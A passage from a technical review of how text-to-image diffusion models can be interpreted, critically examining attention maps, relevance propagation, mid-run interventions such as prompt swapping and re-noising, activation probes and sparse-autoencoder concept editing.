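Averaging also gives every attention head equal weight. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) gets better maps by choosing the heads most relevant to a concept. *Conceptrol* (2025) examines models that take a reference picture as well as a prompt. Its best map for the word "avocado" scores 0.99 for matching the avocado in the image, where 0.5 is chance. No map for the reference picture scores above 0.38, and one highlights a dog. For diffusion transformers,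 *ConceptAttention* (2025) reports sharper maps from the output of the attention layers than from the attention weights.

Even a cleaner map may not isolate a word's effect. Styborski and colleagues point out that the text encoder mixes information between words before cross-attention, so the vector for "hat" already contains information about the puppy wearing it. In their example, the maps for "puppy" and "hat" are dim, while the map for the token that marks the start of the prompt is bright almost everywhere.

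Their alternative is to change the word and see what happens. They replace one word's vector with a random one from the vocabulary, run the text encoder and the denoising network again, and measure the change in the predicted noise at each position:

map(n) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, prompt) − ε_θ(x_t, t, prompt with word n replaced)‖²

Each map averages the change in output over many random replacements of one word. It resembles the maps by Lemke and KC, which compared predictions with and without the whole prompt, but it shows the effect of a single word. In the example, "puppy" and "hat" produce distinct regions. The maps are direct evidence of influence, because a position is bright only if changing the word changed the output there.

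The heat map's brightness is hard to compare between steps because any change in the clean-image estimate is scaled by √ᾱ/√(1−ᾱ) in the predicted noise. On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the same change in the picture produces a squared difference in predicted noise about 320 times smaller at t = 750 than at t = 250. A word could therefore have its largest effect on the picture at the steps where its map is faintest. Multiplying the map by (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ would correct for this.

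### Relevance propagation

Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, tried a method that works backward through the network and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it. If neuron j contributes z_jk to neuron k, which is its activation times the weight of the connection, the simplest rule is

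R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) · R_k

A neuron with a relevance of 1 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 0.75 and 0.25, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If the contributions were 3 and −2, the rule would pass back 3 and −2, which still add up to 1 but are much larger. Other rules limit such large values, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that researchers should justify their choice of rule for each layer. Transformers need special rules to keep the scores stable, according to *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026).

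Auman and colleagues' tool saves more than 500 activation states during a run, then traces relevance from the last step back to the first. For the prompt "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", every word had little relevance at step 2, and the scores for "photo" and "window" were slightly negative. "Cat" and "sitting" had gained relevance by step 13 and dominated at step 30. Auman and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually improving its focus.

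This trend comes from one prompt, and several features of the method make it hard to interpret. The tool rescales the latent's relevance at every step, so total relevance is no longer constant over the run, and a larger score at step 30 need not mean more influence. It also converts relevance scores into heat maps with the image decoder, which was built for latents of real pictures. Auman and colleagues don't specify their propagation rules or test whether the maps are faithful. Their study with 35 participants mainly covered the website's usability and how well people felt they understood Stable Diffusion.

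More direct measurements of the prompt's influence suggest the opposite trend. *ELROND* (2026) measures the gradient that reaches a word in the prompt and finds it largest at the noisiest steps. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports an experiment with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in which skipping cross-attention after the first ten steps left the final image essentially unchanged, while skipping it at the start clearly changed the image. If the same is true of Auman and colleagues' cat example, their charts show the words' relevance peaking at steps where the words had little effect on the image.

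The same experiment is a problem for attention maps because the late maps tend to be the sharpest and most convincing, yet the network can do without the attention they show. Attention may follow the horse at those steps because the horse is already in the image.

### Removing what the maps highlight

Researchers have argued for years about attention in language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and in which removing the most-attended words often had little effect. It concludes that looking at attention can't distinguish what causes a model's behavior from what merely accompanies it.

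The strongest recent test in image generators is Wu and Summa's *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). At each step of Stable Diffusion 3, they found the position that received the most attention in each head and blocked it, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. They ran 553 prompts and used CLIP to score how well each image matched its prompt.

| Positions blocked | Change in CLIP score | 95% interval |
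| --- | --- | --- |
| Top one in layer 12 | −0.0005 | −0.0017 to 0.0007 |
| Top one in layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | −0.0001 to 0.0020 |
| Top five in layer 12 | +0.0011 | 0.0003 to 0.0020 |

The changes were all below 0.002, the level under which Wu and Summa had decided to treat a change as negligible. The top position in layer 12 received about 9.5% of all attention on average before they blocked it. They conclude that how much attention a position receives doesn't reliably predict whether the model needs it to match the prompt.

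Blocking the most-attended positions changed the pictures' appearance about six times as much as blocking the same number of random ones, so attention indicates influence of some kind. CLIP scores are also coarse and could miss a change in the horse's pose. Most of the blocked positions belonged to the text, but Wu and Summa didn't determine whether they held meaningful words or just padding. Their result therefore undermines the assumption that more attention means more importance, but it isn't a direct test of DAAM's map for "horse".

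In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for two newer transformers, FLUX.1 and Z-Image. Some attention gathers at fixed positions with no special content. In FLUX.1, the bottom-left corner of the image is among the five most-attended positions in 18% of the attention heads. A map of the attention that each image position receives could therefore have a bright corner whatever the picture contains. Disturbing these positions often had limited effects, but disturbing the heads with the most concentrated attention changed the images more than disturbing other heads did.

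Other experiments support more specific readings of attention. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) ranks a generator's heads by their relevance to a concept such as animals, then disrupts them one at a time by multiplying their attention maps by −2. The concept disappears after far fewer heads are disrupted when the order starts with the most relevant heads than when it starts with the least relevant. This is causal evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter for the concept, but it doesn't show that any one head's map marks the right region.

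Attention maps can also help predict results without faithfully explaining them. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses early maps from FLUX to predict the quality of the finished image. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) examines prompts that mention an object that shouldn't be plainly visible in the image, such as one named after the word "no". In three generators, the unwanted object appeared more often when its name received more attention. This correlation may be enough for someone who wants to stop bad runs early, but it doesn't establish that the attention produced the object.

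A saliency map should also change substantially when the network's weights are replaced with random ones, a basic check that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. If the map doesn't change, it isn't explaining the network. Park and colleagues don't report this check, which would be especially informative for the early DF-RISE maps, where the pattern of the noise could shape the result.

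A stricter check compares a method's predictions with what happens when someone intervenes. *DifFRACT* (2026) estimates how strongly internal features of FLUX.1 influence one another, then switches features off in the original model and measures the effects. For 51 features on the image side, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68, where 1 is a perfect ranking. *DifFRACT* traces features rather than drawing saliency maps, but the same check would work for DF-RISE. An experimenter could replace the highlighted part of the latent with fresh noise at one step, finish the run, and see whether this damages the image more than replacing a random patch of the same size. If the early maps are right about the horse's head, replacing that region at step 2 should change the horse more than replacing a patch of sky does.

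## Changing a run midway to find when each feature is fixed

To find out whether the finished picture depends on a particular step, an experimenter has to change something at that step, let the run finish, and compare the result with an unaltered run. A feature, such as a horse's color, is fixed once such changes no longer affect it. Intermediate images and heat maps can't replace this test, because an intermediate image shows only what a viewer can see at a step, and a heat map shows only which regions affect the network's output there.

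Researchers have altered runs by adding noise to a picture and removing it again, swapping the prompt, and changing the spacing of the steps, none of which edits the network's activations. A feature can survive one kind of change but not another, so a claim that a feature is fixed by step 12 only makes sense for the kinds of change the experimenter tried.

### Adding noise to a finished picture and regenerating it

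A noise-and-regenerate experiment starts with a finished picture. The experimenter uses the forward equation to add noise up to a chosen level t, producing x_t, then denoises x_t with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Anything the new picture shares with the original, beyond what any two pictures would share, must have survived in x_t. Features that vary between repeats were not yet fixed at that noise level.

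Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, used this design to divide a run into stages. First, without using a generator, they made two noisy copies of one celebrity portrait and one noisy copy of another. They compared the copies using LPIPS, a standard estimate of visual difference, and averaged the results over 200 such sets. With little noise, the two copies of the same face looked alike and the third looked different. This contrast faded as the signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as ᾱ/(1−ᾱ), fell from 1 to 0.01.

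They then regenerated pictures with a trained model and found roughly the same boundaries. The last three columns below show these boundaries as shares of a run with evenly spaced steps.

| Stage | Signal-to-noise ratio | What the new picture keeps | Linear | Cosine | Rectified flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | Below 0.01 | Broad features such as overall color | 32% | 6% | 9% |
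| Content | 0.01 to 1 | Recognizable content | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| Clean-up | Above 1 | Nearly everything | 26% | 50% | 50% |

The coarse stage takes about ten steps of a 30-step run on the linear schedule but only two or three on the other schedules. Even the signal-to-noise boundaries between stages may not apply to larger pictures. Averaging four neighboring pixels halves the amplitude of the noise and leaves broad patterns intact, so the same face remains visible through more noise when it covers more pixels.

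Choi and colleagues set the stage boundaries by looking at example reconstructions, so the boundaries are approximate. Their training results give the stages some indirect support. When they gave the clean-up stage less weight in training, FID improved from 7.86 to 6.92 for faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 for birds. Giving that stage almost no weight left visible noise in the pictures, so the network still has to learn it.

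They describe what the network learns in the clean-up stage as detail imperceptible to people, but some instruments can detect it. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, took real photographs various fractions of the way to pure noise, regenerated them, and ran a detector of AI-generated images on the results. The content stayed the same in photographs taken up to 60% of the way, yet the detector gave high "fake" scores even to those taken less than 4% of the way. Passing photographs through the encoder and decoder alone had little effect on the detector, so most of the evidence it used came from the denoising.

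The 60% figure doesn't show when content becomes fixed, however, because Cozzolino and colleagues ran DDIM backward from the photograph instead of adding random noise. This inversion produces a noisy latent that leads back to the same photograph. If it were perfect, every feature would survive from any depth, so the features lost at greater depths reflect the inversion's errors. Testing which features can still change at a given depth requires adding fresh random noise.

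### The noise level at which the class changes

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran the random-noise version on a much larger scale. Their generator takes no prompt or class label and makes 256-pixel pictures like those in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They regenerated 10,000 photographs, ten per class, from a series of noise levels up to t = 1000. To measure what survived, they passed each original and its regenerated version through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and compared the activations in every layer.

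The last layer, which gives the class scores, stayed similar until about t = 500 and then dropped sharply. The early layers, which respond to small, local features, changed gradually. Beyond the drop, the order of the layers reversed, and the early ones were the most similar. Three other classifiers showed the same pattern.

An ordinary run reaches t = 500 halfway through. On the linear schedule, the signal-to-noise ratio there is about 0.085, inside the content stage of Choi and colleagues. This point comes much later than theories of sudden commitment suggest for well-separated classes. The rule of thumb ᾱ ≈ 1/d gives about 0.000005 for a color picture of this size, which is below the level where a run on the linear schedule starts. But ImageNet's classes share many backgrounds, such as grass and sky, so they should separate later than the rule predicts.

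Some of the sharpness could arise because Sclocchi and colleagues plotted the most common similarity at each noise level rather than the average. If the regenerated pictures form two groups, those that kept their class and those that lost it, the most common value jumps as soon as the second group outnumbers the first, even if pictures move between the groups gradually. A follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), averaged over 10,000 pictures instead and still found a sharp drop, at around 60% of the way to pure noise. The two studies used generators from different papers, which may explain the difference in timing.

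In the first study's examples, parts of the old picture turn up in the new one after the class has changed. A leopard becomes a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colors and black spots. A car becomes a sofa whose armrests have the shape of the car's headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues conclude that small features can outlast the class, and say they disagree with Ho and colleagues, who found that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

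The layer measurements don't settle this disagreement. Early layers of a classifier also respond to patches of color, and the frequency argument predicts that broad patches will survive longest. A brown area that stays in the same place could keep the early layers similar whether or not a paw survived inside it. Blurring both pictures before comparing them would help, because the similarity should fall if it depends on paws and ears.

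Sclocchi and colleagues explain their result with a simplified model in which each picture grows from a tree. A class produces parts, each part produces smaller parts, and so on down to the visible pieces. There are v possible items at each level, each item splits into s parts, and it can do so in m equally good ways. An exact calculation can then work back up from noisy pieces to the class. If p is the average belief in the correct item at one level, the average belief one level higher is

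p′ = (p^s + f · q · (1−p^s)) / (p^s + f · (1−p^s))

Here f = (mv−1)/(v^s−1) is the share of wrong combinations that stand for an item, and q = (m−1)/(mv−1) is the chance that such a combination still stands for the correct item.

With the values v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2 from their simulations, a belief of 0.35 in the visible pieces rises to 0.38 one level up and to 0.97 after ten levels. A belief of 0.25 falls to 0.23 and then to 0.03 after ten levels, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. The dividing line is near 0.29. A slight increase in noise can therefore destroy all evidence of the class while hardly affecting the evidence for each piece. (The full calculation also passes information back down the tree.)

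For comparison, they repeated the analysis on data with two classes and no tree. The class still changed at a particular noise level, but all the classifier's layers followed the change, and the order didn't reverse. So this kind of experiment doesn't automatically produce the reversal, although these data also lack the patches of color that could explain the reversal in photographs.

The follow-up asked whether parts of a picture change together. Sclocchi and colleagues regenerated 344 photographs 128 times each, divided every picture into 49 patches, and used CLIP to measure how much each patch had changed. They then calculated

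χ = Σ_ij C_ij / Σ_i C_ii

where C_ij is the covariance between the changes in patches i and j. If every patch changed independently, χ would be 1, and if the patches changed in perfectly coordinated blocks of five, it would be 5. It peaked at 60% to 70% of the way to pure noise, around the point where the class changed. In random textures with no tree structure, χ kept rising all the way to pure noise. A peak in the middle is what the tree predicts, because a change high in the tree alters a whole block of pieces at once.

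CLIP may exaggerate the effect. Its description of one patch also depends on the rest of the picture, so a new class could shift the descriptions of many patches even if the pixels in each patch had changed independently. The random textures didn't go through CLIP, so comparing against them doesn't rule this out.

### Swapping the prompt partway

Switching prompts midway through a run shows how long the prompt matters, which noise-and-regenerate experiments without a prompt don't show. In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) started runs with one prompt and finished them with another. When the second prompt covered only the last 7% of the denoising, it had no visible effect. When it covered the last 30%, the picture mixed the two prompts, with a lion and honey in place of a lemur and cards. When it covered the last 60%, it completely overrode the first prompt.

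This demonstration used only one pair of prompts, but it motivated Balaji and colleagues to train separate networks for different stages of denoising. They reasoned that a generator relies on the text in the early steps and makes little use of it in the late ones.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 could skip cross-attention after the first ten steps, but this only shows that the network no longer needs the original prompt. It doesn't show that the network ignores prompts from then on, because a different prompt at the same step could still change the picture, as the lion did.

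Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turned the demonstration into a measurement. They start with a plain prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and choose starting noise that doesn't produce the feature being tested. At some step they change the prompt to "a realistic photo of an old person" and let the run finish. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then checks whether the person is old. They repeat this for every step and many starting noises to measure how often changing the prompt at each step succeeds.

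They did this for about 800 descriptions in five generators. Three of these were transformers: PixArt-alpha, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The order was much the same in all five. A swap had to come early to change the style, time of day, weather, season or color. Age and gender could change until around the middle. Accessories stayed open longest among the human features:

| Generator | Latest swap with a 70% success rate | Latest swap with a 50% success rate |
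| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 47% of the way through | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |

For physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, success had already fallen to 50% when the swap came 31% of the way through.

These results also suggest that a feature can become visible before it is fixed. On the map by Prasad and colleagues, faces separated by gender about 20% of the way through a run. If a new prompt can still change gender until the middle of the run, an early clean-image estimate could show a man who might still become a woman. This is a likely reading but not yet a direct finding, because the two studies used different prompts and measures.

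When a feature is fixed depends on the surrounding scene as well as the feature. A midway change could still produce a baby later in a run for a playground than in one for a bus stop, while a teenager could be produced later at the bus stop. Medical scrubs had to be introduced earlier in a street than in a hospital, and a horse in a living room had to be introduced unusually early. Sammani and colleagues conclude that a feature is fixed earlier when it doesn't fit its setting. A timetable that gives one step for "clothing" would average over large differences like these.

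They also report that the two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, fix features earlier and more abruptly than the others. Their noise schedules may explain part of this, since the image emerges from the noise sooner in a rectified-flow run than in a run with the linear schedule. Plotting success against the signal-to-noise ratio would show whether the networks themselves differ.

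Earlier swaps produce the new feature, such as old age, more often, but they also replace more of the original picture. In an editing test with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 starting noises each, Sammani and colleagues used CLIP to compare the edited pictures with the originals. The similarity was 0.93 when they swapped at the point with a 30% success rate, 0.89 at 50%, 0.84 at 70% and 0.77 at 90%. Swapping to remove a feature gave less stable results, and they didn't use it as their main measure.

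A late swap also gives the new prompt fewer steps to act. If a hat fails to appear, adding one might have been impossible by then, or it might just have needed more steps than remained. One way to distinguish these cases is to change the input for a fixed number of steps and vary when the change starts.

Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, changed the inputs midway through runs of transformer models that edit photographs. These models normally receive the photograph and an instruction at every step. For a window of steps within a 50-step run, they removed the photograph and replaced the instruction with a caption of the desired result, then restored both. In the smaller version of FLUX2-Klein, early windows produced better-looking pictures but kept less of the original. As a window of any given length moved toward the end of the run, the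 scores returned to those of an ordinary edit, so late inputs had little effect on them.

A window covering steps 11 to 16 worked well across the models. On a benchmark of real editing requests, scored by an AI judge, it raised the smaller FLUX2-Klein model's overall score from 7.11 to 7.67 out of 10 and the larger one's from 7.74 to 7.96. The gain in visual quality depended on removing the photograph, but when Troeshestova and colleagues removed it and kept the instruction, the results matched the request less well because nothing described the finished scene.

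For some small, local edits, the network's attention to the photograph stayed high through the final steps, even though switching inputs that late did not change the average scores. The average covers many kinds of edit and could hide an effect on the local ones. If it does not, this is another case in which strong attention is a poor sign of influence on the result. Lettering inside a picture may also still be changeable at late steps. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) got better text edits, and kept more of the picture's look, by starting its changes at later steps.

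### Concentrating the steps in one stage

Park and colleagues kept the prompt and the number of steps the same and changed which noise levels the run visits. Their aim was to emphasize one stage and see which concepts got stronger. They call the method exponential sampling, and its formula is

p_t = T − δ^(t+γ), with δ = T^(1/(l+γ))

In this formula, t counts steps from 0 to l, p_t is the noise level at that step, T is the total number of noise levels, and γ controls where the steps are concentrated. Park and colleagues used 30 steps of DDIM with γ = 60. With T = 1000, δ is about 1.08. The schedule starts at 1000 − 1000^(60/90) = 900 and reaches 1000 − 1000^(75/90), or about 684, by step 15. For late sampling, they flip the schedule by subtracting each noise level from T.

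| Spacing | First level | Level at step 15 | First gap | Last gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1000 | 500 | 33 | 33 |
| Early | 900 | 684 | 8 | 74 |
| Late | 1000 | 316 | 74 | 8 |

The paper describes early sampling as concentrated on timesteps from roughly 999 to 700 and late sampling on roughly 200 to 0, which doesn't match the printed formula. Under the formula, the early schedule skips everything above 900. The late schedule stops at 100, where the noise still has about a third of its full amplitude on the linear noise schedule, and must cover the rest in one jump. The code may have handled the ends differently.

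The pictures changed, but positions and poses mostly stayed the same. For "a doctor singing a song", early sampling gave a man with more prominent headphones, and late sampling changed the person's gender. To measure such changes, Park and colleagues wrote 50 prompts with words from Visual Genome, a collection of labeled photographs. Each prompt had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "car moving down the street". They scored how relevant each word was to the U-Net's representation of the image.

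| Part of the prompt | Uniform | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | 21.61 | 19.98 | 21.30 |
| Relation | 2.99 | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| Object | 17.61 | 18.51 | 17.98 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the early stage has more to do with relations and objects. Their evidence for relations is a rise of 0.05, or less than 2%, over 50 prompts. The relation score fell more under late sampling, by 0.59 or about 20%, but neither change has error bars. The object score rose under both early and late sampling, and the subject score fell under both. If the early stage were responsible for objects, taking steps away from it should have lowered the object score. A change that appears under both kinds of sampling looks more like an effect of uneven spacing.

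The scores may also have changed because of how relevance is totalled. The paper's bar charts add up relevance over all the steps of a run. If the table does the same, a word whose relevance is high at noisy levels will score higher whenever a run has more steps at those levels, even if the finished picture is identical.

The biggest difficulty is DDIM's numerical error. Each step treats the predicted noise as constant across a gap between noise levels, which introduces a small error that generally grows with the gap. As the gaps shrink, every spacing leads from the same starting noise to the same picture. So apart from the effect of the levels missing at the ends, the differences between early, uniform and late sampling are numerical error. They can show which features get worse when the sampler takes wide steps through a stage, but not which concepts the network normally works on there.

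Results from Choi and colleagues indicate the size of this error in another model. With 250 evenly spaced steps, their baseline had an FID of 10.88. Moving steps toward the clean end improved it slightly to 10.62, while moving them to the middle worsened it to 12.23. Doubling the number of steps lowered it to 9.74. Park and colleagues used only 30 steps, so spacing could matter even more in their runs.

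They also varied γ from 10 to 190 and saw the emphasis shift, for instance from Abraham Lincoln to the chin-ups he was doing. But by the formula, a run with γ = 190 starts at about level 610. It skips the first 39% of the noise levels and gives the network pure noise when its input should contain a faint picture, so this comparison combines a change of emphasis with a late start. A cleaner comparison would keep both ends of the schedule fixed and repeat each spacing with 30, 300 and 3,000 steps. If the doctor's headphones differ between spacings at 30 steps but match at 3,000, the difference came from the sampler's errors.

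## What the network's activations reveal before the image is visible

Besides swapping the prompt or adding fresh noise, researchers can record the network's activations during a run and check what they contain. They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property such as depth from the activations. If a probe can outline the horse at step 2, while the decoded image still looks like static, the activations already contain the outline in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

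A probe's success means little unless the probe is simple. The network computes its activations from the noisy intermediate, the noise level and the prompt, so they can't contain information that those inputs lack. In a deterministic run, those inputs already determine the finished picture, and a large enough program could predict it by running the generator. A small probe can't do that, so when it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation.

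### Outlines and depth in the first five steps

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether Stable Diffusion v1 represents the layout of a scene, although its training data contained no explicit depth information. They generated 1,000 images, each from a different prompt and in 15 steps. They discarded explicit or distorted images, images without depth (such as black-and-white comics) and images with no identifiable main object. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 to train probes and 371 to test them.

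Two existing networks labeled the finished images. TRACER outlined the main object, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of each pixel. The probes had to predict these labels from activations recorded earlier in the run.

At each position in the image, the outline probe computes

scores = W · a

where a is the list of activations at that position and W holds two rows of weights, one for "object" and one for "background". The higher score wins, and the probe then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. It uses the same weights at every position, so it can't easily succeed by learning that objects are usually in the middle. The depth probe works the same way with a single row of weights. The researchers trained a separate probe of each type for each of the 15 steps and each of the network's 16 self-attention layers, which are the layers where positions in the image exchange information.

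They scored outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
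| Image decoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoising network | – | 0.30 at best | – | 0.95 at best |

Accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and hardly changed afterward. In one example, the depth probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS failed on the decoded images until step 11.

The untrained network serves as a control. A layer can have more than a thousand activations at each position, and a probe with that many inputs may find accidental patterns. A network with random weights provides just as many inputs, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.85 must come from what the trained network learned. The Dice scores exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a probe without useful information will tend to label everything as background, which scores close to zero. Labeling everything as object would score 0.40 for an object that fills a quarter of the picture,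 and 0.84 is a strong result even against that higher baseline.

The comparison with MiDaS is weaker evidence. MiDaS was trained on ordinary pictures, so it can fail on a noisy one even when the depth information is there. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg also ran it on decoded noisy intermediates instead of clean-image estimates, which show layout sooner. The activations therefore show depth well before the noisy frames do, but their lead over the clean-image estimates is probably smaller.

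### Moving an object by changing the activations

A probe may extract information that the network never uses. For example, a layer might contain an outline of the horse as a by-product that later layers don't use. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that high probe accuracy can't rule this out, so they also changed the activations to see the effect on the finished picture.

The researchers shifted an object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations in the second half of the network until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. The prompt and starting noise stayed the same. They did this with five different shifts for each of the 371 test images, which gave 1,855 runs, and used TRACER to find the object in each new picture.

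The altered pictures had a median overlap of 0.69 with the requested outline, compared with 0.46 for the unaltered pictures. In a similar experiment with shifted depth maps, changing every self-attention layer during the first three steps reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

This is good evidence that later layers respond to the information the probe extracts. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful control, but random damage would seldom put an object in a requested place. For outlines, extending the changes beyond the first five steps had almost no further effect, and changes made only in later steps couldn't move the object effectively.

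The researchers also edited a few depth maps by hand. Copying an object's depth into another part of the map produced a second object there. Increasing an object's depth made it look farther away, and in some pictures it also became blurred or smaller, although the prompt hadn't changed.

### A dictionary of concepts at the first step

Unlike a probe, which only detects properties chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder learns its own set of concepts by representing activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion v1.4 activations from 200,000 prompts, with separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of 50-step DDIM runs.

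At each position, the autoencoder turns 1,280 activations x into strengths z for 5,120 possible concepts, then tries to reconstruct the activations:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

TopK keeps the 10 or 20 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂. Each column of W_dec is the vector for one concept, the pattern of activations that the concept adds. The reconstructions captured between 36% and 78% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer, the time and k, so the dictionaries leave out a good deal of what the network computes.

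The concepts start out numbered but unnamed. To label them, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 prompts and used existing vision networks to name and outline the objects in the finished pictures. A concept got the label "horse" if the region where it was active overlapped enough with the outlines of horses. The required overlap was 0.5, measured as intersection over union (the area shared by two regions divided by the total area they cover). A concept can have several labels, and the method summarizes them by averaging their word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together). Many other projects ask a language model to describe the pictures that activate a concept most. Tinaz and colleagues avoided this because language models can describe objects that aren't there or give the wrong locations, and because running them on many images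 costs too much.

The method predicts where a palm tree will appear by taking the strongest concepts at each position and marking the positions where their labels are close in meaning to "palm". The researchers tested this on nouns from 5,000 new prompts. With first-step activations from the bottleneck, the coarsest part of the U-Net, the average overlap between the marked positions and the objects in the finished pictures was about 0.26. The clean-image estimate at that step gave no visual clue to the scene. The overlap was much higher by the middle of the run and then leveled off.

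How impressive a score of 0.26 is depends on the object's size, because marking the whole image scores exactly the share of the image that the object fills. For an object filling 26% of the picture, a guess with no information about location would do just as well. The score could also understate what the activations contain, because the bottleneck has only 8 × 8 positions and can't produce a precise outline. The paper's examples are more persuasive than the average score. In a picture of men walking on dirt in front of palm trees, the first-step maps put each named thing in roughly the right place.

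Some of the overlap could also come from concepts that Tinaz and colleagues found to be active only in certain corners or along certain edges, whatever the image contained. If such a concept covered the top of the frame, it could be labeled "sky" and then correctly predict sky at the top of most pictures. The early concepts are also vaguer than the late ones. The average similarity between a concept's labels and their mean was 0.59 at the first step and 0.66 at the last.

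### Editing concepts early, midway and late

The researchers then used the dictionary to edit images. To put a dog in the top-left quadrant, they added the vectors for "dog", multiplied by a strength β, to the activations there and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quadrants, and counted an edit as successful if the object's center fell in the chosen quadrant. By chance, an edit would succeed 25% of the time.

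To change the style or setting, the researchers added the vector for a single concept (a cartoon look, a beach with sea and sand, or paintings) at every position. They used 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if the new picture had a higher CLIP similarity to the concept than the original did.

| Part of the run | Object in chosen quadrant | Style edit successful | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Visual change (LPIPS) |
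| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 40% | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Edits made early in denoising moved objects, but style edits at that stage rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Midway through, style edits worked and left the arrangement mostly intact. One midway attempt to move a book instead turned a teacup in the chosen quadrant into a book and left the original book in place. Late edits changed only minor textures.

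The success rates for style rest on a lenient criterion, because any rise in similarity counts and even a random change would sometimes produce one. This explains how late edits could succeed 78% of the time while barely altering the picture. The size of the rise is more informative, and it was about three times as large for edits made midway through denoising as for edits made at either end.

The figures for moving objects don't separate the effect of timing from that of edit strength. The strength β was 4,000 early, 400 midway and 1,000 late, so the edits that worked were also by far the strongest. Stronger midway edits might have moved more objects, but they might also have ruined the pictures, since edits at β = 400 already caused visible distortions. Testing several strengths at each stage would settle this.

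Tinaz and colleagues suggest that their early edits had to be so strong, with large values of β, because information can leak around them. The edits were in the bottleneck, which a U-Net's skip connections bypass, so the second half of the network still receives unedited information about the scene. Information can also leak through classifier-free guidance, because the sampler combines the edited prediction with an unedited one made without the prompt. Leakage also makes failed edits hard to interpret. If an object doesn't move, its position might already be fixed, or enough of the original information might have bypassed the edit to keep it there.

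The result for style appears to conflict with *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, in which Görgün, Sammani and colleagues found that a prompt swap had to come early to change the style. But a new prompt affects the picture through the text, while a style edit changes the activations at every position directly, so a style could still respond to an edit after it stops responding to the prompt. The early style edits may also have failed because the first-step dictionary had no good entry for a cartoon look. The researchers chose first-step concepts by matching their labels to those of the concepts they had picked at the midpoint, and early labels are less reliable.

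### Following one concept through a run

If each step has its own dictionary, we can't directly tell which entry at the midpoint corresponds to a given entry at the start. A single dictionary for the whole run would solve this, but successive activations are so similar that most of its entries would describe what carried over from earlier steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) first remove the part of each activation that can be predicted from earlier ones, in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*.

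They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, ten steps apart, for 50,000 images. A linear formula predicted each set of activations from the previous one and explained 67% of the variance. They kept the first set and, for each later one, only the part that the formula failed to predict:

r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

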